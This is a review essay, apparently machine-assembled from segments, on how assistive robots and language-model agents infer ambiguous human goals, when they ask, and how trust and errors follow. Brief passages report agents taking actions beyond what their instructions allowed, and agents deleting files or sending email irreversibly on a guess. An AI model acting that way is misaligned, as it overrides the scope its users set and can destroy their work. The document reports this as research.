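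People may give up quite large decisions if this makes the team work better. Freedman, Levine and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Gombolay and colleagues in which people were content to let a robot decide who did which job and when. These decisions are about how to reach a shared goal. A cook might let the robot decide who rinses the berries but still want to choose between a pie and a smoothie.

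### Steering people towards a different plan

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, 2017) describes a robot that tries to guide people towards a better strategy, sometimes against their preference. It keeps guiding them only if they are willing to adapt. If someone resists, the robot does what they want so that it keeps their trust.

*Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* gives the example of a robot that can reach its destination by two paths. The person steers left, but the left path is much longer, so the robot tries to go right. The robot checks which path it and the person have each been favouring over the last few steps, and estimates the person's adaptability, roughly the chance that they will switch to the robot's choice.

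As a made-up example, suppose the robot starts by treating the person as equally likely to be adaptable or stubborn. When the robot insists, an adaptable person switches 80% of the time and a stubborn one 10%. If the person keeps steering left after the robot insists once, the probability that they are adaptable falls to 0.18, and after a second refusal it falls to 0.05. The robot should soon give in, unless the right-hand path is so much better that even a small chance of agreement justifies another try.

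In Nikolaidis's experiment, this approach improved the team's performance compared with always following people's preferences. The robot sometimes worked towards something people hadn't chosen, but their trust in it stayed high. This is the best evidence here against the simple claim that such help always reduces trust.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows. The robot's strategy was better, so people who went along with it gained something, whereas someone making a pie gains nothing from a robot that wrongly makes a smoothie. The robot also gave in when people resisted, and the comparison with an obedient robot can't show how much of their trust depended on that. Still, the experiment suggests that designers shouldn't treat every departure from a person's choice as equally harmful. A robot that proposes a different plan and accepts a refusal may do much less damage than one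 that mistakes the person's goal and keeps going.

### Feeling misread or patronised

The hardest harm to measure is the feeling that a robot has misunderstood you or thinks you can't manage. In a study of home robots reported by Chanseau (2019), participants considered booking a doctor's appointment the most critical of four tasks, and they didn't want the robot to choose the date because this made them feel "infantilised". They also felt less in control when the robot did a task automatically.

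This example resembles the case of a person who hasn't decided yet, since participants may have had no date in mind. The objection was to the robot making the choice, so even a convenient date could have felt patronising. Offering three dates might remove that objection, but better goal recognition wouldn't. However, people's feelings about a type of help don't show whether they trusted the robot less afterwards.

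In Baraglia and colleagues' experiment, one robot stepped in only when people seemed stuck. Its help implied that they were struggling, and one participant noticed that it "would only complete actions that I was unable to complete", but the complaints were mostly about its slowness. People may not have taken the help as a comment on their ability because laying out a tray is so easy, and less personal than a doctor's appointment.

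People may also not realise that they are being helped. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, showed people illustrated stories in which they had to find a medical kit on a floor of a building. A robot put the kit in its wagon and left the wagon in another room. Only 6 of 31 people thought the robot was helping them when it did this without showing anyone what was in the wagon, but 25 did when it stopped to show them. In a second story, the number rose from 6 to 24 out of 27 when the robot announced which rooms were empty.

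The difference is large, but the two versions of each story differed in more than appearance. A person who hadn't seen inside the wagon couldn't know where the kit was, so the robot's work saved them little or no time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some help is useless until people know about it than that people misjudge useful help. Participants also only read about the robot, which knew their goal, and they didn't rate their trust in it.

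A person could easily misread the purpose of work that several likely goals share. If a robot clears the counter before the person has chosen a recipe, it may look as if it is tidying up for its own reasons. A short explanation, such as "you'll need space for either of these", would make the purpose clear and tell the person which goals the robot is considering.

An experiment that Heron and Lau ran in November and December 2025 shows that people can trust a robot more when it offers help and comments on their feelings. Twenty-nine people worked with Misty, a small social robot, to find out who had taken a laboratory robot and where it was. In the first puzzle, Misty knew the culprit but could answer only yes-or-no questions. In the second, people searched computer logs and could ask Misty for advice.

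One version of Misty offered encouragement and guidance when it inferred that someone was hesitating or frustrated. It might say, "I can tell you're frustrated, don't worry!" The other mostly answered questions and made brief check-ins after a silence. Heron and Lau's main analysis left out five people whose speech the robot had largely failed to understand. Among the other 24, average trust on two scales from 0 to 100 was as follows:

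| Measure | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust as experienced during the task | 39 | 67 | 0.004 |
| Judgement of the robot's performance | 59 | 77 | 0.022 |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | 60% | 66% | 0.47 |

Comments on people's frustration don't seem to have put people off overall, though they could have come across as condescending. It's hard to tell what raised trust, because the responsive robot did many things differently. According to manual coding of the conversations, it contributed reasoning in 37% of exchanges, compared with 12% for the neutral robot, and made unhelpful contributions in 2%, compared with 8%. People may have trusted it more because it gave better advice.

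The result is also less certain than it looks in the table. With all 29 people included, the estimated advantage fell to about 7 points on both scales, and the range of plausible values included zero. Heron and Lau point out that leaving people out could have exaggerated the effect if the robot's style influenced how well the conversation went. Assignment wasn't fully random, because some people didn't turn up and others took their places.

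Heron and Lau found that the failed conversations affected the emotional side of trust more than people's judgements of the robot's reliability. If this holds up, feeling misread may do harm that a designer wouldn't detect by asking only whether the robot is reliable. But this is only a hint from five failed sessions, and the robot had misheard people's words, which is different from helping them towards the wrong goal.

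### Recovering after a wrong guess

A robot that has misread someone can at least stop making things worse. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, people regained control by steering against the robot, and the robot's movements then differed enough for software to detect the problem early. Nikolaidis's robot yields when people resist it.

Neither approach is enough when the person's goal isn't on the robot's list. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), the robot checks whether any goal on its list can explain what the person is doing. If none can, it hands back control, watches the person finish the task, and adds the new goal. It performed better than earlier forms of shared autonomy when the person's goal was missing from the list. A robot like this would probably have stopped pulling Aronson and Short's participants away from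 the cups, because none of its three goals explained their steering.

These methods correct the help but may not restore trust. Someone who has just had to force a robot arm away from the wrong cup may expect to do it again. To find out whether trust recovers, experimenters would have to measure it before a mistake, straight after it, and again once the robot has corrected itself. Heron and Lau criticise the usual practice of giving a single questionnaire at the end, because it shows little about how trust breaks down and recovers during a task. They used end-of-session questionnaires themselves, but also recorded the conversations.

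How quickly trust returns after a mistake matters to a designer choosing between apologies, explanations and getting the next guess right. An early mistake does little harm in a long task if trust returns as soon as the robot does something useful. But if people stop accepting help after one mistake, the robot can't show that it has improved.

### The missing comparison

A more direct test would keep the amount of help the same and change only the goal it serves. Suppose people lay out breakfast trays next to a robot that has its own space and dishes, so that wrong help wouldn't block anyone or give them anything to put back. The robot could prepare items for the tray the person has chosen, items that several trays share, or items for a tray they haven't chosen. In a fourth condition, it could wait until the choice was obvious. Repeating the test with a shared space and a single set of dishes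 would show how much obstruction and wasted effort add to the effect of wrong help.

The experiments described here mostly leave out undecided people, and Chanseau's appointment example suggests that they may object to different things than people who have already decided. They might not mind a robot that gets the cereal out early, but resent one that has already poured the milk. A future experiment should have some participants choose a tray beforehand and others decide as they go.

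After several trays, the robot would offer to help with a new task, and people could accept or refuse. This would measure cooperation without relying on what people say about trust. The experimenters should also ask about trust at the start, because Freedman, Levine and colleagues expect people who already trust a robot to accept more of its help. Without that baseline, a refusal might reflect an attitude the person had before the robot did anything.

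The experiment would need more people than most of the experiments above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, experimenters need about 64 people in each. Having everyone try every version of the robot would reduce the number, but a bad experience with one version could affect how people treat the next.

The rate of refusals would also help a designer set a threshold for acting. If people turned down future help only when the robot had got in their way, the designer could have it work elsewhere and give it a fairly free hand to guess. If they also turned it down after harmless work on the wrong tray, the loss from those refusals could replace the made-up penalty of 6 in the A/B example.

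## Ways of finding out the goal sooner

A robot eventually runs out of work that the likely goals share. Once the berries are clean and the counter is clear, it has to wait or guess if it still doesn't know whether the person is making a pie or a smoothie. It can find out sooner by getting the person to do something that reveals more about the goal, by asking, or by noticing quickly that its belief about the goal no longer fits what the person is doing. Sometimes it also has to realise that the person wants something it hadn't considered.

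### Prompting the person to steer more revealingly

People with severe motor impairments often steer a robot arm with controls that handle only one or two kinds of movement at a time. As in the feeding experiment, they therefore have to switch between control modes, and some modes reveal more about the goal than others. If two cups stand side by side, moving the robot's hand sideways shows which one the person wants, but moving it up or down doesn't.

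Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, built a system that chooses the mode for the person. It simulates a short push in each direction, works out what the belief over goals would then be, and scores the result:

D = w · (Γ · Λ · Ω) + (1 − w) · Υ

Γ is the probability of the most likely goal, Λ is the sum of the differences between every pair of probabilities, and Ω is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. Υ measures how fast the probabilities would move apart if the push continued. Gopinath and Argall set the weight w to 0.5. For each mode, the system adds up the scores for all the movements that the mode allows, and it picks the mode with the highest total.

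Suppose a sideways push would change the belief about the two cups from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. Then Γ is 0.8, Λ and Ω are both 0.6, and their product is 0.288. An upward push would leave the belief at 0.5 each, so the product would be zero. The product is also zero if a push rules out ten objects but leaves the last two tied, although Υ may partly offset this.

Eight people tried the system with a joystick and with a head array, a headrest with three switches. In one task they reached for one of five objects, and in the other they poured out a cup and put it down. The robot blended its own commands with theirs throughout. In some trials they could press a button to have the system choose the mode, and had to at least once.

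With the head array, people pressed significantly fewer buttons when they had this option. With the joystick, they switched modes less often, but their requests offset the reduction. They didn't finish significantly faster with either device. They succeeded in 92.5% of trials, compared with 97.9% when they did all the switching themselves, and almost all the failures were in the pouring task. Most people preferred having the option, but only half found it user-friendly. They often asked for a mode and then switched out of it without moving, so the robot learned nothing. Gopinath and Argall suspect that people didn't understand how their movements would help the robot.

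In a follow-up, the robot did more of this work itself. Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, had the person and the robot take turns. When the robot was unsure of the goal, it used its turn to move to a nearby position, or switch to a mode, where the person's next input would be most informative. It gave each option s the score

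D(s) = I(input; goal) − λ · Σ b(g) · distance(s, g)

Here, I is how much the next input is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the goal. The second term is the average distance to the goals, weighted by their probabilities b(g), and λ sets how much this distance counts. The robot therefore tends to choose informative positions that are also close to the likely goals.

Nine people steered a simulated robot with a breath-controlled sip-and-puff device. One version of the robot used its turns to seek information about the person's goal. The other used them to move towards the most likely goal, or towards the average position of any that were tied. With the information-seeking version, people finished sooner, needed fewer turns and mode switches, and thought the robot identified their goal faster. But they felt the other version was better at helping them towards the goal, perhaps because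 its moves looked more like progress. People couldn't interrupt either version during its turn.

A robot's movements can also show the person which goal it has inferred. If an arm moves efficiently towards a box of tissues and a cup stands in the same direction, the person can't tell which object the arm is heading for. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes an arm that chooses its movements partly to make the inferred goal obvious, so that the person can correct a mistake early. This conflicts with working on what the likely goals share, because a movement that helps equally with both objects doesn't show which one the robot has inferred as the goal.

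### Asking and negotiating

The robot can ask the person about their goal, their last action, or which jobs it should take on, and the answer can resolve the uncertainty in seconds.

*Building Helpful Virtual Agents Using Plan Recognition and Planning* (Geib, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2016) describes a virtual robot that confirms a person's goal before it acts. In one example, the robot sees someone put two forks on a table. It estimates a 95% probability that the person is setting the table, 4.5% that they are cleaning the forks, and 0.5% that they are counting them. It asks about the most likely goal first and moves down the list if the person says no. It then offers to set the knives, the spoons, the plates and the glasses, one at a time, and the person can accept some offers and do the remaining tasks themselves.

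If the probabilities are right, the robot needs only about 1.05 questions on average to find the goal. The other four questions are about dividing up the work, so a single offer to do all of it would remove most of the interruption. Geib and colleagues avoided the open question "How can I help?" because the person might then have to answer many follow-up questions about details. They tested the system on three scripted conversations, so we don't know how people would react to five questions about one table. The method protects people well from being helped towards a goal they didn't choose, but the robot does none of the work that the likely goals share while it waits for answers.

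*Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (Idrees, Yun and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot designed to assist people with conditions such as dementia, who may skip steps or switch between tasks. The robot watches through unreliable sensors and asks whether the person has just done a particular action. In 880 simulated trials, it asked 68% fewer questions than a version that asked at every step. It identified the goal only about 1% more accurately than the same kind of recogniser that asked no questions, and predicted the next action 2% to 4% more accurately.

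The gain may be small because the questions are about actions rather than goals. Someone who confirms that they turned on the tap could be washing their hands or filling a kettle. When the simulated person had several goals and the sensors were poor, asking made the robot slightly less accurate, partly because it asked about irrelevant actions. The questions can also help someone with dementia. In one example, the robot notices that the person has turned off the tap without using soap, asks about it, and reminds them.

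To judge whether questions are worthwhile, a designer needs to put a price on them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, propose a measure called clarification utility:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

This counts each question as one extra step. If a robot is right 70% of the time without asking, and it starts asking at 31% of steps, it has to be right about 92% of the time to break even. The robot that Idrees and colleagues tested gained far too little accuracy to make up for the extra steps.

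He and colleagues tested their robot with simulated people over several days and found that asking questions improved both accuracy and clarification utility. The robot remembered the answers, so a question on the first day could help it on later days, a benefit that tests of a single task can't measure.

### Two questions per meal

BALI, the planner in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, asks about the goal itself and tries not to ask too often. It works out the entropy H of its belief over n goals and asks a question when

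H > C · log n

C is the cost of interrupting, which jumps to a maximum after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum. When C is 1, the right-hand side equals the highest possible entropy. Suppose C falls from 1 to 0.5 over ten steps. If four goals are equally likely, the robot can ask again after one step. If their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it has to wait seven steps.

BALI then picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the likely dishes are oatmeal and a parfait, because either answer rules one out. But the rule for when to ask depends only on how unsure the robot is and how recently it asked, not on whether the answer would change the robot's next action or whether that action can be undone.

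The main test was 967 simulated cooking sessions with recipes that averaged about 23 steps. Each simulated cook was making one of 30 recipes and never made a mistake, so any extra steps were the robot's fault. The table shows the average number of extra steps:

| What BALI knew beforehand | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| No list of recipes | 4.90 | 3.12 or 4.10, depending on the language model |
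| The 30 recipes | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| The 30 recipes and many ways to make each | 0.12 | 0 |

The competing methods, which had no list of possible recipes, added 11 to 14 steps, so BALI did much better even without asking questions. Unlike most of them, it also planned a few steps ahead. Asking questions raised the share of time steps at which BALI named the right recipe from 57.5% to between 75% and 79%. It asked an average of 1.94 questions per session and saved 0.8 to 1.8 steps, so if each question counts as a step, asking used slightly more steps than it saved. Knowing the possible recipes saved more steps than asking questions did.

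The paper also reports that with questions, BALI's last wrong guess came 6% to 7% of the way through a session. This can't be right if BALI named the wrong recipe at more than a fifth of the time steps, so the claim that its predictions settle early needs checking.

Three people from the research group also cooked with a real robot and mock ingredients. One asked for "something quick" and started on a smoothie. The robot correctly predicted a fruit recipe but started blending when it should have fetched more ingredients. A rule that accounted for irreversible steps might have made it check first. Another person was making a salad, and the robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. The answer helped it choose the right steps, although the person still marked a later one as a mistake.

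### When the person changes their mind

BALI assumes that the goal stays the same. *I've Changed My Mind*, by some of the same researchers, describes a robot that expects the goal to change. In one example, a robot is bringing a bricklayer sand, water and buckets when rain forces the crew to work indoors. The site is too noisy for conversation, so the robot must infer the new job from what the bricklayer picks up. The water and buckets are still useful for cleaning, but more mortar would be a waste. So work that suits many goals is also more likely to remain useful if the person changes their mind.

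The robot keeps track of several subsets of the person's past actions. As long as at least one subset fits a stored way of reaching a goal, it treats the goal as unchanged. When none fits, it infers that the goal has changed and decides which earlier actions are still relevant, discarding the most specialised first. A general action, such as chopping vegetables, is more likely to be part of the new recipe too.

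The robot chooses its next action by counting how many plausible goals each action would serve and favouring the highest total. Doing this shared work also reveals the person's goal sooner, without asking them anything or moving them somewhere they didn't want to go. The pie and the smoothie share three ingredients, so a cook working alone might not reveal the recipe until the fourth action. If the cook fetches the blueberries, the robot fetches the sugar, and the cook fetches the lemon, then the cook's third action has to be something like getting the butter or the yoghurt, which reveals the recipe.

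This depends on the rules of the test, in which the robot and the person take turns and nobody can repeat an action or skip a turn. Once the robot has run out of work that the likely goals share, it has to do something more specific and may get it wrong.

The simulated cooks could switch between any two of 30 recipes, giving 870 possible switches. When they switched partway through, the robot identified the new recipe sooner than the main competing method, guessed correctly more often and caused fewer extra steps, even when cooks made mistakes 10% of the time. The competing method allowed for changes of goal but relied mostly on recent actions and depended on the cook doing something revealing. When the goal never changed, both methods settled on the right recipe at about the same point, roughly halfway through.

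In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers started making a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put the yoghurt in a glass instead of the blender, while the competing method didn't detect it until the last step.

A simpler way to handle changes of goal is to let old evidence fade. When the person stops steering, Gopinath and Argall's recogniser gradually returns to treating all the goals as equally likely. In simulations where the goal changed often, it was right 87% of the time, about the same as a standard Bayesian method that allows for changes. Fading suits joystick control, where new evidence soon arrives, but it suits cooking less well because a cook who pauses to answer the phone probably still wants to make the pie.

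### When the goal isn't on the list

All of these methods can go wrong if the person wants something the robot hasn't considered, and, as with an unlisted word in the block game, the robot's probabilities may not reveal the problem. Suppose the robot considers only two goals, and the person's movements would have a one in 10,000 chance under the first and a one in a million chance under the second. Neither goal explains the movements well, but the robot gives the first a probability of 0.99. Zurek and colleagues saw a robot arm's belief in a wrong goal quickly rise to nearly 1 in this way.

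When the person's goal is not listed, work that the listed goals share may still be useful by luck, but only for a while. In an example from *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021), a person wants to open a drawer, but the robot's list has only a notepad and a tape measure. The notepad is next to the drawer, so the robot's help is useful at first. Then the person steers towards the drawer, the robot pulls towards the notepad, and the arm gets stuck between them.

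Zurek and colleagues' robot is designed to hand back control at this point. In its simplest form, its check on the most likely goal is

confidence = t · k / (2E)

Here t is the number of steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can move, and E is the extra cost of the person's path compared with an efficient path to the goal. The person's share of the command is 1 divided by the confidence, capped at 100%. After ten steps in three dimensions, an extra cost of 3 gives a confidence of 5, so the person supplies 20% of the command. If the extra cost is 15 or more, the person has full control.

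Eleven people tested this with a simulated arm. When they wanted a goal that wasn't on the robot's list, the robot handed back control. They then needed less effort (p = 0.0005) and followed the intended path more closely (p = 0.005) than with blending, which kept helping towards the wrong place. They did about as well as with no help, but they gave the robot low ratings until it had learned the new tasks from five demonstrations of each.

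The check can also misidentify why the person's behaviour doesn't fit. Someone who moves in an unexpected direction may have made a mistake, changed their mind or had an unlisted goal all along. According to *SARI* (2022), robot arms with fixed lists of goals treat an unlisted goal as a mistake and steer the person back towards a known one. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* would infer a switch to another recipe on its list. Zurek and colleagues' robot hands back control, which is the safest response if it can't tell these cases apart. They acknowledge, however, that it could mistake a very clumsy person's movements for a new goal.

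### Revising the list during the task

The robot arm in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (September 2026) keeps changing its list of possible goals, such as "open the oven". Each goal is a weighted guess in a particle filter, a method that tracks something uncertain with a changing set of such guesses.

A language model receives a description of the scene and the goals that the person has already completed or rejected. It proposes goals many times over, and the system groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when the estimated coverage reaches 95%:

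coverage = 1 − (goals proposed only once) / (all proposals)

After 40 proposals, for example, the system can stop collecting more if only two goals have come up exactly once. It drops those two and gives each remaining goal a starting probability in proportion to how often the language model proposed it. The person's steering then updates the probabilities. If the person steers more than 90 degrees away from the direction the robot would take for each goal on the list, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals. Opening the oven might also lead the model to add "put food in the oven".

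Coverage measures how thoroughly the system has sampled the goals the language model can generate, not how likely the list is to include what the person wants. Coverage can reach 100% even if the model never generates the goal of freezing the berries. Dropping goals that came up only once also removes some of the unusual ones. The 90-degree test is also lenient and could miss a case like the drawer next to the notepad. The main protection is still that the robot's help is weak enough for the person to override.

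In the user study, the robot arm succeeded more often and finished faster than CASPER and SAPS on familiar tasks, even though people told SAPS what they wanted. On unfamiliar tasks, the arm had no suitable skills, so people had to do everything themselves the first time. It then wrote new skills based on what they had done, and everyone succeeded by the third attempt. SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time on these tasks. The study didn't include a version with a fixed list, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from revising the list.

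### What each approach costs the person

The methods differ in how much they interrupt people, how long people wait for the robot to compute, and what makes them fail. The computing times come from different computers and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Approach | What the person has to do | Computing time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a control mode (Gopinath and Argall) | Press a button and steer in the chosen mode | 2–2.5 seconds per request | People may leave the mode without moving |
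| Offering to do parts of the task (Geib and colleagues) | Answer up to five questions in the examples | Under a second | Each must understand the other's terms |
| Asking about actions (Idrees and colleagues) | Answer a question at about a third of steps | 11–29 seconds per step | Several goals combined with poor sensors |
| Asking about the goal (BALI) | Answer about two questions per meal | 12–14 seconds per step | Assumes the goal doesn't change |
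| Drawing out the goal with shared work (*I've Changed My Mind*) | Nothing extra | 2–5 seconds per action | Needs a complete list of goals |
| Revising the list (*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*) | Keep steering | Runs in the background | May never propose an unusual goal |

When the list of likely goals is reliable, it seems best to start by using shared work to draw out the person's goal, since this barely burdens the person and the work is useful anyway. If the list may be incomplete, the robot also needs a way to hand back control. Questions are more useful once the shared work is done, or when the person will soon have to wait for the robot.

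A robot's computing time could matter as much as the number of questions it asks. Someone can answer "red or white sauce?" in two seconds, but a robot that computes for 12 seconds before every step will hold up most cooks. It could rinse the berries during some of that time.

Most of the evidence on asking questions comes from simulated people, who answer every question correctly and never get annoyed. The BALI paper leaves people's reactions to its questions for future work. Until someone measures those reactions, designers can only guess how much a question bothers someone, just as they can only guess how much a wrong one-pot dinner does, and they can't tell whether two questions per meal are too many.

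## Language-model assistants given ambiguous requests

People usually tell a language-model assistant what they want in writing, and they often leave out details that matter. The assistant can't watch them reach for the butter or steer towards a cup, and it may work alone for an hour after a single message. It also has to think of the possible goals itself, because it isn't given a list of them.

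A language-model assistant is in one way better placed than a robot, because it can look for clues in the person's files before it changes anything. Many of these assistants are agents, which can use tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent with such tools can spend money in ways the person didn't intend or overwrite family photos. They argue that people and agents should discuss goals and plans early enough to correct misunderstandings before the agent does something that can't be undone.

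### What "clean up this project" could mean

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "clean up this project" and goes to lunch. The programmer may want it to reformat the code, delete unused files, or restructure the code into a more sensible arrangement. Some first steps help with all of these, and others help with only one:

| Step | If they want reformatting | If they want unused files deleted | If they want restructuring | Undoing it |
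|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code and its history | Helps | Helps | Helps | Nothing to undo |
| Run the tests | Helps | Helps | Helps | Usually nothing to undo |
| List files that seem unused | No use | Helps | Helps | Ignore the list |
| Reformat every file | Does the job | No use | Helps a little | Restore the old versions |
| Delete files that seem unused | May do harm | Does the job | May do harm | Sometimes impossible |

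Running the tests first shows the agent what works now, so it can check later that its own changes haven't broken anything. Reading the code may also reveal the goal. If the project's history shows that somebody recently moved half the files into new folders, the programmer probably wants the agent to finish restructuring.

Deleting files is much riskier. A file that no other file mentions may still matter, for example because somebody runs it by hand once a year. Version control, software that keeps earlier copies of a project, can bring back a deleted file, but only if somebody had saved it there.

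A software agent, unlike a kitchen robot, can also do the uncertain work on a copy. Suppose deleting the right files saves the programmer 5 minutes, repairing a wrong deletion takes 20 minutes in the original project, and throwing away an unwanted copy takes 1 minute. By Horvitz's formula, the agent should be 80% sure before it deletes anything from the original, but only 17% sure before it deletes files from a copy. A copy doesn't help with sending an email, because the agent can't take the email back.

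Once the agent has done the work that the likely goals share, it can ask a question that is easier to answer, such as "Should I delete these twelve files?" instead of "What do you mean by clean up?"

### Answering before the request is complete

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that language models commit early. The study split 600 complete requests, such as writing a function or querying a database, into small pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later piece added one detail. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Nobody told the models under test that more details would follow.

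In one of the problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that receives the melting rate last may already have answered three hours. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five hours, and the model has to replace its earlier calculation.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the request came in pieces. The rewording explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance. The models could often still do the task, but much less dependably. When Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times, a model's score in its better runs fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

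In the code and math tasks, scores were lower when the model answered early. The average was 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues didn't set when the models answered, so some of this difference may come from the problems rather than the timing. They couldn't make the comparison in the other four tasks because the models usually attempted an answer straight away.

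Another of their tests gives better evidence that earlier mistakes keep hurting a model's later answers. At the end of some conversations, the simulated person repeated every detail in a single message. GPT-4o then scored 77% on four of the tasks, up from 59% without the reminder. But it scored 91% when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The earlier exchange therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the final message contained the whole request.

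Even correct programs were 27% longer when the request came in pieces. Laban and colleagues attribute the longer answers to models building on earlier attempts without removing assumptions that no longer held.

The simulated people in these tests had a fixed goal and always supplied every detail in the end. They also revealed details more slowly than most real people would. However, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it became less reliable even when Laban and colleagues split requests into only two pieces.

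### Do newer models still do this?

Two repetitions from 2026 give quite different impressions. One appears in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026), which two of the original researchers co-wrote. When the simulated person held back details and revealed them in two later messages, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 99% to 96% on math problems, from 80% to 76% on database queries, and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. On questions that required searching through documents, it fell from 65% to 46%. Each test had between 50 and 200 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

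In September, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reported a much larger effect. They adapted 414 of the original tasks, again splitting them into small pieces. Eight models averaged 91.7% with a single message and 55.4% with the pieces. Two of the newer models show how much the effect depended on the task:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, in pieces | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, in pieces |
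|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Math | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Calling software tools | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

The effect has therefore persisted, but it is now small for some models on some tasks, particularly coding. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational coding may have helped reduce it.

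The database results should be read with caution. Five of the eight models, including models of very different ability, scored 42% or 43% with the pieces, so something in the test itself might have held them back. The test also limited the length of each reply, including the model's reasoning. That limit was looser in the conversations than in the single-message tests, so it probably doesn't explain the drop.

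*You Changed Your Mind* also shows that when people think aloud while deciding, an assistant may help towards an option they have rejected. In some conversations, the simulated person suggested a change and then rejected it, so the original request still stood. Average accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4%, and 60% of the new errors contained the rejected suggestion. In one case, the person suggested raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then dropped the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway.

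In the July tests, GPT-5.5's math score also fell, to 87.5%, when the person twice finished one task and moved on to a related one. The model had to keep some of the earlier details and drop others. When Tack and colleagues combined these switches with late details and corrections, the score fell to 80.5%.

Premature answers are only one explanation for such losses. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up information before they answer. For some, rewriting the question as conversational clues caused much of the loss, before any conversation took place. *ToolTurns* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, but part of that difference may come from how the test scored reused information.

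Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because they misunderstand what the person means, not because they lack the ability to do the task. A training experiment in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) supports this. Fairly small models were trained to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to the complete request. They then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so early commitment seems to be at least partly a tendency that training can change.

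### Asking compared with assuming

In the conversations above, the model received the missing details whether or not it asked for them. An agent that starts work from one vague request may never get them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. A language model shortened each report, removing details such as error messages. Agents then worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with a simulated person who could answer questions.

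Every model solved significantly more problems when it had to ask questions than when it worked from the short report alone, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. The simulated person could also tell agents which files to change, which may have made asking seem somewhat more useful than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 requested this information in only 12% of problems, so it probably benefited less than most of the other models.

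When asking was optional, most models were bad at judging when to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full or a short report and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the short reports. With a stronger instruction that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask on 18% and asked unnecessarily on only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instruction. Llama 3.1 70B asked unnecessarily on 93% of the full reports under the stronger instruction.

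These models are now old, but newer ones also differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave each of three models 100 sessions of simulated office work with details missing:

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
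| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

An agent can wait until halfway through a task to ask what the user meant if its work so far suits every reading of the request. If it has already chosen one reading, the answer may come too late to save the work done on it.

Guessing matters more when an agent controls systems that other people rely on. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless but incomplete instructions for running such systems. They tested five combinations of agent and model across Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, looking for actions that went beyond what the instructions allowed. They conclude that missing details mainly make agents guess rather than fail. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks could therefore reward an agent for a lucky guess.

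An agent that asks clarifying questions can still misunderstand the answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *SWE-Clar* from real freelance jobs on Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent could ask a simulated client as many questions as it needed, but then had to build the software without further help. The researchers questioned a separate copy of the agent, with the same conversation in its memory, about what the client wanted. This tested the agent's understanding without giving hints to the copy that wrote the software.

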